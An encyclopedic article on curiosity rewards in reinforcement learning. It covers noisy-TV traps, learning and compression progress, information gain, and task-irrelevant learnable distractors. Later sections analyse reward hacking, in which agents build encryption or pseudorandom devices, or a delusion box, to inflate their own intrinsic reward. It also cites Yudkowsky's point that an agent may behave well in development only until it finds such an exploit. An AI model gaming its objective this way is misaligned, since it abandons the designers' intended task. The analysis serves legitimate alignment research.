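# Curiosity captured by learnable but task-irrelevant complexity

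## Rewarding an agent for what it can learn

Some artificial learning agents receive a reward for reducing their uncertainty about the world, either alongside a task reward or in place of one. Researchers devised such rewards to make agents explore, then refined them so that agents would not spend their time on pure randomness. However, an agent can still earn the refined rewards by learning things that are irrelevant to its task. For example, a robot that has to find the exit of a building could earn them by learning the pattern of the carpet. The carpet is a learnable distractor, a source of structure that the agent can learn but that does not help with its task.

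### Rare task rewards

These agents use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action, and then receives a new observation and a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that selects its actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. The agent starts without a description of the environment, so it must divide its time between actions that have worked before (exploitation) and actions whose results it cannot yet predict (exploration).

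The method works poorly when rewards are rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a simulated maze of nine rooms, in the room furthest from the goal, and rewarded it only for reaching the goal. With that reward alone, the agent never reached the goal in any trial, so it never received a signal to learn from. The usual way to make an agent explore is to add random variation to its actions, but this often fails too. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) tried it on three simulated control tasks, including one that rewarded a car only for escaping a valley, and the agent almost never reached the goal in any of them.

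An engineer can sometimes write a reward that guides the agent step by step, but this takes fresh work for every environment. The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes from its own experience or learning, apart from any reward for the task. The usual practice is to add the two:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \beta \, r_t^{\text{intrinsic}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic part. There are several kinds of intrinsic reward. Some depend on how rarely the agent has visited a state, for example. The kind that matters most here starts from a predictive model: the agent learns to forecast its next observation from its current observation and action, and its reward is the size of the forecasting error. In unfamiliar places the forecasts are bad and the reward is high. As the model improves the reward falls, and the agent moves on.

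This works surprisingly well in some settings. In the nine-room maze, the agent with the added prediction-error reward typically learned to reach the goal every time. Burda and colleagues also trained agents on prediction error alone, with no task reward. These agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70 to 75% of 48 Atari games, depending on how the system encoded the screen, though in a few games they did worse. Burda and colleagues attribute the good results to game designers, who lay out their games so that new sights and progress tend to go together. If so, there is less reason to expect curiosity to improve performance in an environment that nobody designed for a player.

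### The noisy TV and the two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction-error reward fails when the agent encounters a source of randomness. The standard example is the noisy TV, a screen that shows static or jumps to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. The agent cannot learn to predict the next picture, so the error stays high and the agent keeps earning reward for watching. Burda and colleagues point out that even an agent with a perfect model of the environment receives an expected reward equal to the entropy (inherent randomness) of each transition, so it seeks out the most random transitions available. When they put a noisy TV in their maze, learning slowed drastically.

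The failure comes from mixing two kinds of uncertainty. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness in the world, and no amount of data removes it. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. For example, an agent that knows a coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and more flips will not improve that forecast. If the coin's bias is unknown, the agent also has reducible uncertainty, because with enough flips it can work out how often the coin lands heads.

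Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and the agent considers the two cases equally likely. Before the first flip, its uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit, exactly as for a fair coin. If it knew the bias, it would still have about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each flip. The difference, 0.53 bits, is what the agent can expect to learn about the bias from the first flip. It can expect to learn roughly 0.21 bits more from the second flip and less from each later one, because it had only 1 bit of uncertainty about the bias to begin with. A reward for learning should exclude the 0.47 bits that remain on every flip, which a reward for surprise includes.

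In practice, though, an agent observes only its total error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, break that total into three terms: noise in the environment, bias (the error that remains because the model is the wrong kind) and variance (the error from having seen too little data). A curious agent should look for places where the variance is large, but a large total error may come from noise or bias instead. For example, a weak model can fail to predict an encrypted stream, which then behaves like a noisy TV even though it follows a strict rule and isn't random.

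### Three rewards for learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, recognised the problem early, and his papers of 1991 to 2009 are the origin of the main remedies. His first curious agents, of 1990, received a reward in proportion to prediction error. In the following year Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, observed that such an agent will settle on the parts of its environment that are inherently unpredictable, and he proposed a reward for the improvement of the predictor in place of its error. This is learning progress. In its simplest form,

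$$r = e_{\text{old}} - e_{\text{new}}$$

where $e_{\text{old}}$ is the model's error before an update and $e_{\text{new}}$ its error afterwards. On static the two errors are equally large, and they cancel.

Schmidhuber tested the idea in a small artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. A second module estimated how reliable the predictor was in each situation, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate. The predictor's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its predictions could improve. Schmidhuber measured success by the quality of the model, and the agent had no further task in which to use it.

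In a recent version, *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measure error as the logarithm of the mean squared difference between the predicted and the actual observation. They train a second network to estimate the old model's average error in a given situation, rather than running the old model again on each new observation. The reward is that average minus the new model's actual error. They prove that without the averaging, the reward can be negative even when the agent has learned something.

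Information gain approaches the same end through the agent's beliefs. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown facts about how the environment works, and $h$ for everything the agent has observed so far. The agent holds a probability distribution over $\theta$, and after taking action $a$ and observing the next state $s'$ it updates that distribution. The reward is

$$r = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid h, a, s') \;\|\; p(\theta \mid h)\,\big]$$

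The symbol $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here, the reward is how far the agent's updated belief (the posterior) lies from its earlier one (the prior) after an observation. The information gain is the average of this reward over the observations that might follow. It equals the expected fall in uncertainty about $\theta$, in bits if the logarithm has base 2. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, write the same quantity as the expected surprise of the next state minus the irreducible part of that surprise. For the biased coin, this is the earlier calculation of 1 bit minus 0.47.

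Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, combined this measure with reinforcement learning, so that an agent learns sequences of actions that work as experiments. Calculating the measure exactly is impractical for a large neural network, because it requires the full posterior over all the network's weights. Houthooft and colleagues made an approximation practical for simulated robots by using a network that stores a probability distribution for each weight and measuring how far an update shifts those distributions. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved that information-gain rewards converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment. This matters because any added reward changes the problem the agent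 is solving. If the added reward never fades, the policy that maximises the total reward may not be the best one for the task.

The third reward measures learning by the length of a description. A model that gives high probability to what actually happened allows a short encoding of it, so better prediction means better compression. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines compression progress as the number of bits by which an improved model shortens the description of past experience:

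$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

Here $C(p, h)$ is the length in bits of the history $h$ when the agent encodes it with the model $p$. Suppose an agent has recorded 1,000 symbols that alternate between 0 and 1, storing each as one bit. Once its model learns the alternation, a short rule and a count are enough to reproduce the record, so the reward, which is the number of bits saved, is close to 1,000. A record of 1,000 fair coin flips still takes about 1,000 bits however long the agent studies it, so it yields almost no reward. Schmidhuber's example is the law of gravity, which takes only a few symbols to write and shortens the record of every falling apple.

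Both models have to encode the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to improve merely by moving on to simpler data. The comparison also takes a lot of computation, because it may mean running two models over everything the agent has observed. Schmidhuber lists an accurate and computationally efficient measure of progress among the work still to do.

The three rewards are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues show that, if the agent's beliefs are approximated perfectly, compression progress is also a divergence between the earlier and later beliefs, taken in the opposite direction from information gain, and that the two directions agree for small changes. Hou and colleagues show that, for independent observations with Gaussian noise, their version of learning progress is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and is otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. They call this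 relation monotone, but a lower bound and a shared zero do not guarantee that more information always brings more reward.

### Four sources of experience

Schmidhuber illustrates compression progress with two extremes. An agent that stays in the dark can soon compress its unchanging input completely, and an agent facing a screen of white noise can never compress its input, so neither has any progress left to make. The table adds two learnable patterns and gives the reward from each source, for an agent that measures its own learning accurately and has already worked out the odds of the noise.

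| Source | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known constant | None | None | None | None |
| Pure noise | Without end | None | None | None |
| Learnable pattern that serves the task | Until learned | Until learned | Until learned | Until learned |
| Learnable pattern that does not serve the task | Until learned | Until learned | Until learned | Until learned |

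The last two rows are identical. The three formulas depend only on the agent's model and its observations, not on the task. The agent can still be influenced by the task reward, but only slightly when that reward is rare, which is when an intrinsic reward is needed. The agent's priorities then depend on how much it can learn per step, and an easy but useless pattern can bring more reward per step than a difficult one that matters for the task.

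*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) argues that an agent without external rewards should work out how the world works, in the hope that the knowledge will later help it to gain them. In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber assumes that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past can only help with external tasks, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm. This assumption is easiest to accept for an agent with time to learn everything. Schmidhuber's agents can carry out only a fixed number of computations per second, so studying one pattern leaves them less time for others.

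Researchers are still improving methods for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Hou and colleagues describe robust exploration near noisy TVs as an open problem, because most existing filters need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data. Furutanpey and Dustdar add an explicit penalty for transitions that stay random after the agent has learned their odds. Even if this work succeeded completely, it would remove the reward for noise but would not change the last row of the table.

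## Why learnable information need not be useful information

An agent rewarded for learning gets as much reward for a bit of information about the carpet as for a bit about the way to the exit. This does little harm in a small environment, where the agent can learn everything, but in a large one it may run out of time before it learns the useful part.

### The curse of curiosity

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, treat the whole environment as a single unknown, $\mathcal{E}$. The designer does not know which environment the agent will face, but assigns a probability $p(e)$ to each possible environment $e$. The entropy of the environment is

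$$\mathbb{H}(\mathcal{E}) = -\sum_e p(e) \log_2 p(e)$$

The initial entropy over environments is the average number of bits the agent needs to identify its environment. The amount the agent has learned after some time is this initial entropy minus the entropy that remains given its observations.

If the agent will play one of 1,024 known arcade games, the entropy of its environment is at most 10 bits. If it will control a robot in any physical setting, the number of possible variations is intractably large, and if the possible environments form a continuous range, the entropy is typically infinite. Lu and colleagues call an agent "curiosity-driven" if it gathers these bits indiscriminately. Such an agent may spend its lifetime gathering irrelevant bits, which they call the curse of curiosity. An agent with limited memory could not store everything it found.

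Entropy depends only on how probable events are, not on what is at stake. Lu and colleagues repeat a 1966 example from the decision analyst Ronald Howard, in which a person is equally likely to lose everything on the stock market or eat whale steak for supper, so news of either event carries the same amount of information.

Arumugam and Van Roy (2021) point out in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn* that the best policy is often a deterministic function of the environment, so an agent that has identified its environment could work out how to act. But it rarely needs to learn that much, because many environments that differ in detail have the same best policy. Lu and colleagues give the example of an environment in which a large fraction of states bring heavy penalties. The agent should avoid those states, so it has no use for the details of how they work. Lu and colleagues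 propose directing the agent towards a learning target, a smaller unknown that is enough for acting well.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the curse with Burda and colleagues' noisy TV experiment, but the example matches the argument only loosely. The agent in that experiment was rewarded for prediction error, whereas Lu and colleagues' entropy argument applies equally to an agent that ignores noise.

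### An example with two rooms

Suppose a building has two rooms, and an agent visits one of them at each step. The task room contains a lock with a 10-bit rule. Each visit yields 0.5 bits about the rule, so 20 visits are enough to learn it. The other room is an archive of 10,000 bits unrelated to the lock, and each visit yields 1 bit. The building's total entropy is 10,010 bits, of which about 0.1% matters for the task.

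An agent that always takes the larger immediate gain visits the archive 10,000 times before it first visits the task room, and it learns the rule on visit 10,020. An agent that chose rooms at random would learn the rule after 40 visits on average, so curiosity is about 250 times slower here than choosing at random. Planning further ahead does not help. If the agent has 10,000 visits or fewer, it gathers the most information by spending all of them in the archive.

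If a coin of known bias replaces the archive, the agent leaves at once, because another flip teaches it nothing. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical learning agents, includes a similar comparison in which agents start in a grid world next to a tile that produces random observations. Two agents that seek improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly, while an agent that seeks information gain ignored it.

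If the archive is endless, the agent never leaves it and never learns the rule. This can happen even if the archive contains only the recorded results of old coin flips. A record stays the same when the agent returns to it, so reading it removes uncertainty about a lasting feature of the building, whereas watching a fresh flip of a known coin does not. Whether a string of random symbols counts as noise or knowledge therefore depends on what the agent's model represents as a fact about the environment.

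### How large a task reward has to be

A task reward can compete with the archive. Suppose the lock pays 1 unit of reward on each visit once the agent knows the rule, and nothing before that. The agent's total reward is the task reward plus $\beta$ times the information gain. If it looks only one visit ahead, it chooses the archive whenever

$$\beta > \frac{r}{g_{\text{archive}} - g_{\text{task}}}$$

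where $r$ is the task reward it expects from a visit to the task room, and $g_{\text{archive}}$ and $g_{\text{task}}$ are the information gains from a visit to each room, with the archive's the larger.

Once the agent knows the rule, $r$ is 1 and $g_{\text{task}}$ is 0, so the agent chooses the archive if $\beta$ is above 1 unit of reward per bit. Before the agent knows the rule, $r$ is 0 and it chooses the archive at any positive weight. If lucky guesses yielded an average of 0.1 units per visit during that period, the threshold would be 0.2. The threshold also depends on how many bits each visit to the archive yields, so a weight that works well in one building can fail in another. At 100 bits per visit, any weight above 0.01 would draw the agent away from a lock it already knew how to open.

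An agent that plans over its whole life does better, provided it knows how much task reward the rule can bring. With 1,000 visits, it can use 20 to learn the rule and then collect 980 units of task reward, plus $10\beta$ for the information. Staying in the archive brings $1{,}000\beta$, which is now the larger total only if $\beta$ is above about 0.99. However, an agent that has never received the task reward cannot know its value from experience.

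Designers can also lower the weight during training, and the formula that Caron and colleagues use allows this. An agent that already knows how to open the lock would then eventually leave the archive. The change would not help the short-sighted agent that has yet to learn the rule, because a smaller weight reduces both information gains in proportion, so the archive's gain is still larger.

*Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes the weight as how much immediate performance an agent will sacrifice to improve its knowledge. A very large weight gives priority to information even when it has little practical relevance. The proposed method estimates how large the weight must be for information gain to compete with regret, the reward the agent gives up by not taking the best action. It also lowers the weight as the agent's uncertainty about a relevant unknown approaches its minimum. In the two-room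 building, this works if the designer names the lock's rule as the relevant unknown. If the designer names the whole building, uncertainty stays high until the agent has finished the archive.

### Finite, slow and unbounded distractors

A common reply to these worries is that a distractor stops producing curiosity reward once the agent has learned it. Whether this is adequate depends on how long that learning takes.

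A finite distractor runs out well within the agent's lifetime. The archive of 10,000 bits delays an agent with a million visits by only 1%, so the reply is a good one in this case. A slow distractor also gives less and less reward, but too slowly for the agent to leave within its lifetime. The same archive is a slow distractor for an agent with only 5,000 visits. An unbounded distractor gives more reward than the task room for as long as the agent stays, so the reply is false. Distractors can also add up, so a thousand finite archives in a row hold the agent for as long as one archive a thousand times the size.

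Caron and colleagues state this reply most precisely. They prove that information gain falls to zero and that the value of each policy under the combined reward converges to its value under the task reward alone. The proof assumes that the environment follows a fixed rule with Gaussian noise, and that the agent's beliefs settle on the correct rule as observations accumulate. In an endless archive, the agent's beliefs never settle in this way, because there is always more that it has not seen.

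Their analysis also shows how slow the decline can be. For one standard type of model, under certain smoothness assumptions, the information gain shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/(2 + d/\alpha)}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations, $d$ is the number of dimensions in the model's input (states and actions together), and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true rule is. Take $\alpha = 1$. In 2 dimensions, reducing the gain tenfold takes 10,000 times as many observations. In 10 dimensions, it takes a trillion times as many. Caron and colleagues note that this rate is for passive or random sampling, and that an agent that chooses its observations well may be able to beat it. Still, a robot's camera supplies far more than 10 dimensions, so a guarantee about the limit may have little bearing on what the robot does in its working life.

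Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, approach the question from the side of the data. They measure how many bits the past of a data stream provides about its future, and find that this total can behave in three ways as the observation time grows. They illustrate them with three simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each equivalent to a string of 0s and 1s:

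- In a chain where one fixed rule linked neighbouring spins, the total stayed constant. Only the last spin helped to predict the next, and there was nothing more to learn from a longer stretch.
- In a chain where the strength of that link changed every 400,000 spins, the total grew logarithmically, because a longer stretch gave a better estimate of the current strength.
- In a chain with links over many distances, whose strengths also changed, the total grew as a power of the length. Longer stretches kept revealing weaker and more distant links.

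A coin of unknown bias is an example of the logarithmic case. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the first thousand flips provide about 4.4 bits about the bias, and the first million only about 9.4. Such a coin would not delay the agent in the two-room building, because even the first flip provides only about 0.28 bits, less than a visit to the task room.

Power-law growth is more of a problem. Suppose that $n$ visits to a source yield $100\sqrt{n}$ bits in total. The total grows without limit, but each visit adds less than the one before. After about 10,000 visits, the gain per visit drops below the 0.5 bits available in the task room, and the agent leaves. An infinite supply of information can therefore hold an agent forever only if the gain per visit stays above what the agent could get elsewhere.

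Bialek and colleagues show that no stream with constant statistics can meet that condition. The total must grow more slowly than the observation time, so the average yield per observation tends to zero. An unbounded distractor has to keep supplying new material, either because its rules keep changing or because, as with the endless archive, the agent can always move on to another part of it. The archive's records need not share a pattern, so reading one may not help predict the next, but each is a new fact for the agent to learn.

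### Evidence that arrives in stages

In the two-room building, the agent at least receives more reward for more information. Some rewards for learning don't have this property. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, compare policies by the evidence each one collects. One policy explores at least as well as another if its observations could be used to reproduce what the other would have observed, whichever possible world is the real one. They then ask whether an agent that perfectly maximises a given reward can still collect strictly less evidence than it could have.

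One example has 16 equally likely possible worlds, one for each string of four bits. The agent's first action irreversibly commits it to one of two options. The full option reveals all four bits at once, while the staged option reveals three, one per step, and never reveals the fourth. The full option is better as exploration because an agent that knows all four bits can reproduce everything the staged option would have shown. An agent that took the staged option can only guess the fourth bit, and will be wrong half the time.

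Viteri and colleagues calculate the return from each option under four rewards for a change in belief. Let $q$ be the agent's probability for a world before an observation and $p$ its probability afterwards. Each reward is a sum over all the worlds:

- information gain: $\sum p \log_2 (p/q)$
- Brier: $\sum (p-q)^2$
- Hellinger: $\sum (\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$
- absolute: $\sum |p-q|$

The absolute reward is the easiest to check by hand. Under the full option, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, and that of each of the other 15 worlds falls from 1/16 to 0. The absolute changes add up to 1.875. Each step of the staged option rules out half of the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the rest, for a total absolute change of 1, so three steps earn 3. The table gives the returns for all four rewards, with no discounting and with a discount factor of 0.9 (each step counts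 for 90% as much as the one before).

| Reward | Full option | Staged option, no discounting | Staged option, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 | 2.71 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hellinger | 1.5 | 1.76 | 1.59 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3 | 2.71 |

Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent maximising the Hellinger or absolute reward chooses the staged option, permanently giving up the fourth bit, at every discount factor from 0.9 up to 1 (no discounting). By their formulas, the switch to the staged option happens lower, at about 0.56 for the absolute reward and 0.85 for the Hellinger reward. With information gain or the Brier reward, the agent chooses the full option at every discount factor.

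The rewards differ in how they add up. Without discounting, the expected total for either information gain or the Brier reward depends only on the agent's beliefs at the start and end, so splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces earns nothing extra. The Hellinger and absolute rewards measure the length of the path that the beliefs take, so an agent can earn more by learning in stages.

Compression progress has a separate weakness. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with two buttons and one hidden bit. The first press determines what the machine displays from then on. One button makes it display the hidden bit, and the other makes it display a bit chosen at random. Either way, the agent sees a single bit repeated forever. A compressor that does not know which button is which cannot distinguish evidence about the machine from a random bit. They prove that for any compressor without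 this knowledge, however powerful, the buttons can be wired so that an agent can earn the greatest possible compression reward and learn nothing about the hidden bit.

For information gain, Viteri and colleagues also prove a positive result. A policy that collects strictly more evidence always earns a strictly higher total if the following conditions hold:

- The numbers of possible worlds, actions and observations are finite.
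- The agent starts by giving every possible world some probability above zero.
- The agent updates its beliefs exactly.
- The total covers an unlimited time without discounting.

If some policy can collect all the available evidence, only policies that do so achieve the maximum. The Brier reward has the same guarantee. The result extends to some but not all infinite sets of worlds. In another of their examples, where an alarm may ring at any time or never, every policy earns the same undiscounted total of 2 bits, even one that skips the most informative observation. The guarantee also assumes that the agent finds the best policy, and it does not cover approximate beliefs such as those used by Houthooft and colleagues.

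The original two-room building meets these conditions, provided the agent starts with some belief in every possible rule and every possible content of the archive. An agent that maximises its total information gain will then learn the lock's rule, along with everything in the archive. However, the theorem does not limit how long the agent takes to learn the rule, and the total gain is 10,010 bits whether it visits the task room first or last.

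## Patterns an agent creates in order to learn them

The archive in the two-room building was there before the agent arrived, but an agent that can build machines or write programs can make its own distractors. Compression progress, the reward for shortening the description of past experience, is especially vulnerable to this because the agent can arrange for its own records to be long at first and short later.

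### The encryption device

Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in October 2009. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported that he applied the idea to art, science, music and humour, and stressed that what matters is the change in the number of bits a learner has to store. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected during the questions. In *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016), a talk at Stanford University, he recalled that Schmidhuber had proposed better compression of environmental data as the only goal an AI needs, because science and art both improve it. Yudkowsky agreed about science, but according to *AI Alignment*, MIRI's abridged transcript of the talk, he told Schmidhuber that "what really maxes out your utility function" is a machine that encrypts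 data and later shows the agent the key.

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, which is a secret string of bits. The output of a good cipher looks like a series of coin flips, but anyone with the key can quickly recover the message. Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a random 256-bit key and displays the result. An agent that tried a trillion keys per second would need more than $10^{57}$ years on average to find the right one, so it has to store the stream uncompressed until the device displays the key.

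| What the device has displayed | Bits needed by the old model | Bits needed by the new model | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The encrypted stream | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| The encrypted stream and the key | 1,000,256 | Under 1,000 | Over 999,000 |

The new description consists of the key (256 bits), the number of zeros (about 20 bits) and a short instruction to run the cipher. The agent also has to store the cipher's program, but only once.

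The device can then pick a new key and start again. After 1,000 rounds the agent has earned almost a billion bits of reward but has learned only 1,000 random keys that it will never use again. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store a lifetime of sensory input at roughly 100,000 bits per second. At that rate, the million bits in each round would arrive in ten seconds.

### Where the reward comes from

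Compression progress, $C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$, compares the old and new models on the same history $h$, so taking in the encrypted stream carries no penalty. The stream adds a million bits to $h$ in both terms, which leaves the difference at zero. When the key appears, only the second term falls, and the difference becomes positive.

A designer could charge for the stream by rewarding the fall in the total description length from one moment to the next:

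$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{old}}) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{new}})$$

The agent would then lose a million bits when the stream arrived and recover almost all of them when it saw the key, for a net loss of a few hundred bits per round. But the agent's total reward over its life would equal the length of its first description minus the length of its last, so it would do best by keeping its record as short as possible, for example by sitting in a dark room. The change would therefore remove the incentive to explore as well as the incentive to build the device.

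A similar calculation shows how close the encryption device comes to the maximum reward under the original formula. If the agent can always store new observations as they are, each bit it observes adds at most one bit to its description, and it can save that bit only once, so its lifetime reward cannot exceed the number of bits it observes. The device yields more than 99.9% of this limit. Studying falling apples yields less, because part of what a camera records is noise that no law explains. Yudkowsky's claim that the device gives the maximum is therefore nearly right, at least for an agent limited by how fast it can observe.

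The trick works only if the agent builds a device that picks a key at random and hides it until the end. Schmidhuber's agents store their whole history, so if the agent chose the key itself, the key would already be in its records when the stream arrived. The old model could then use the key to describe the stream in a few hundred bits, leaving no progress to reward. The agent may know everything else about the device, including that the message is all zeros. This lets it predict the reward but doesn't help it shorten the stream.

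The agent also needs a model that can represent a decryption program and apply it to old data. Many learners lack one. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π. A short program can compute them, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited stretch of them does no better than guessing. A robot with that kind of predictor would gain nothing from seeing the key. The encryption device is therefore a problem for agents that can write and test programs, but much less of one for the simulated robots and game-playing agents described earlier.

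Yudkowsky used the device to illustrate how people tend to judge a proposed goal by imagining behaviour they already like, while a capable agent searches more options and may find one that meets the goal better and that nobody imagined. An agent could therefore behave well during development only because it had not yet found that option. Yudkowsky also doubts that designers can fix such a goal by forbidding bad behaviours one at a time, because the agent may next choose something that barely escapes the ban. If designers forbade encryption, for instance, there would still be other ways to produce a stream that looks random until the agent sees a secret.

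### Rayhawk's generator and the cost of running time

Steve Rayhawk made a similar objection in 2009 that did not involve encryption. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) describes and analyses it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string (the seed) into a longer string that looks random. Rayhawk's agent first observes $2^n$ bits of output from a generator whose $n$-bit seed it does not know. Storing the output takes about $2^n$ bits. The agent then looks up the seed and replaces the output with the seed and the generator's program, which together take about $n$ bits plus a constant. The reward is about $2^n - n$ bits, which the agent can make as large as it likes by increasing $n$.

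The generator and the encryption device are closely related, because many ciphers combine the message, bit by bit, with the output of a generator. If the message is all zeros, the encrypted stream is the generator's output.

Looks argues that the size of the reward depends on how the agent measures the cost of a description, and on which descriptions it can find. Schmidhuber offers two measures. One is the length of the program $p$ that reproduces the history, written $l(p)$. The other adds the logarithm of the program's running time $\tau$:

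$$C = l(p) + \log_2 \tau$$

Halving the running time is then worth as much as saving one bit.

If only description length counts, seeing the seed doesn't help the agent. It can store the first $n$ or so bits of the output, together with a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces those bits. This description takes about $n$ bits, as does the seed. The program would run for an extremely long time, but this measure doesn't include running time.

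If the logarithm of running time counts too, as in a theoretical scheme called the speed prior, the search adds to the total. Trying $2^n$ seeds against $n$ bits takes about $n \times 2^n$ steps, whose logarithm is $n + \log_2 n$. With the seed, the agent still needs about $2^n$ steps, whose logarithm is $n$, to produce the output. Both descriptions also store about $n$ bits, which cancel out. Looks therefore concludes that seeing the seed gains the agent at most about $\log n$.

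The same measure also limits the encryption device, though less tightly. The search program's total is about 520 bits, with 256 for the stored bits and 264 for the running time. With the key, the total is about 276 bits, with 256 for the key and 20 for the time it takes to produce a million bits. The key therefore reduces the total by only about 240 bits. This is more than $\log_2 256$, which is 8, because searching through all the keys takes vastly longer than producing the stream, whereas in Rayhawk's case the search takes only about $n$ times as long.

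The table compares a million encrypted zeros with Rayhawk's $2^n$ bits of generator output.

| How the agent measures cost | Gain from encrypted zeros (256-bit key) | Gain from Rayhawk's generator ($n$-bit seed) |
|---|---|---|
| Length only, with exhaustive search as a valid description | About 0 | About 0 |
| Length plus log running time, with exhaustive search as a valid description | About 240 bits | About $\log_2 n$ bits |
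| Either measure, with exhaustive search out of reach | Over 999,000 bits | About $2^n - n$ bits |

For the encryption device, the last row is the realistic one. Schmidhuber's agent tests a compressor by running it on the history, and no physical agent could finish a search through $2^{256}$ keys. Until the agent sees the key, the best description it can use is the raw stream. Looks accepts that the objection holds for agents of this kind, and notes that Schmidhuber proposed compression progress for these agents.

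### Weighting data by importance

Looks suggests a remedy called weighted compression progress. The designer decides in advance how much each kind of data matters, and the agent earns reward in proportion. Generator output would have a weight of zero, while books and pictures of human faces would have positive weights. One way to write this is

$$r = \sum_i w_i \big[\, C(p_{\text{old}}, h_i) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h_i) \,\big]$$

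where $h_i$ is the part of the history that contains data of kind $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. Looks thinks human curiosity works in a similar way. People are especially interested in faces and relationships, and he argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience. He describes the weighted version as less elegant but perhaps more practical.

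The remedy assumes that the designer knows what matters before the agent has explored. This is sometimes realistic, as in the two-room building, where a designer who knows about the lock can give the archive a weight of zero. But a designer who could list everything important would have less need for a curious agent. Lu and colleagues' learning target relies on similar knowledge.

Weights also fail if the agent can create data of a kind that has a high weight. Suppose faces have a high weight, and the agent uses a device to encrypt the same portrait 1,000 times with 1,000 different keys. Before the keys appear, each copy takes as much space to store as the original file. Afterwards, the whole collection takes little more than one portrait and the keys. If the weight applies to the decrypted pictures, the agent earns a large reward for compressing data it created itself. To prevent this, the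 designer would have to consider where data came from as well as what it depicts, or measure progress on a fixed set of data that the agent can neither see nor change.

### Ideal and limited learners

The trick depends on the agent's limited computing power. An ideal Bayesian learner updates its beliefs exactly and draws every logical consequence at once. If it knows how the device works, it knows the different stream that each possible key would produce. Soon after the first 256 bits of the stream, only one key is likely to fit, and the learner can predict the rest. It then learns nothing when the device displays the key. For this learner, a round is worth at most about 256 bits, roughly 1/3,900 of the limited agent's compression reward, and it may be worth nothing if the learner's model treats the choice of key as a coin flip with known odds.

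Theorists study such learners under the name of knowledge-seeking agents. Their beliefs take the form of a mixture, $\xi$, which is a weighted average of the predictions of many possible environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares two designs:

- The entropy-seeking agent, introduced by Laurent Orseau, maximises the expected value of $-\log \xi$. It therefore seeks observations that it considers improbable.
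- The information-seeking agent, introduced by Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, maximises expected information gain. It seeks observations that help it to tell the possible environments apart.

The two goals coincide if every possible environment is deterministic. In random environments, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, meaning that each eventually does as well, by its own measure of knowledge, as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Because this result concerns the limit, the ideal agent may still learn the useful part last, as with the archive.

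Mark Ring and Orseau tested ideal agents against a different kind of self-made experience in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with anything it likes. An agent that receives its reward through its observations can program the box to show the highest possible reward. They compared four types of agent and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking one behaves as expected. An ideal agent can work out what its own program will display, so it learns nothing by watching. A limited agent lacks this protection because it can write a program whose output it cannot predict without running it.

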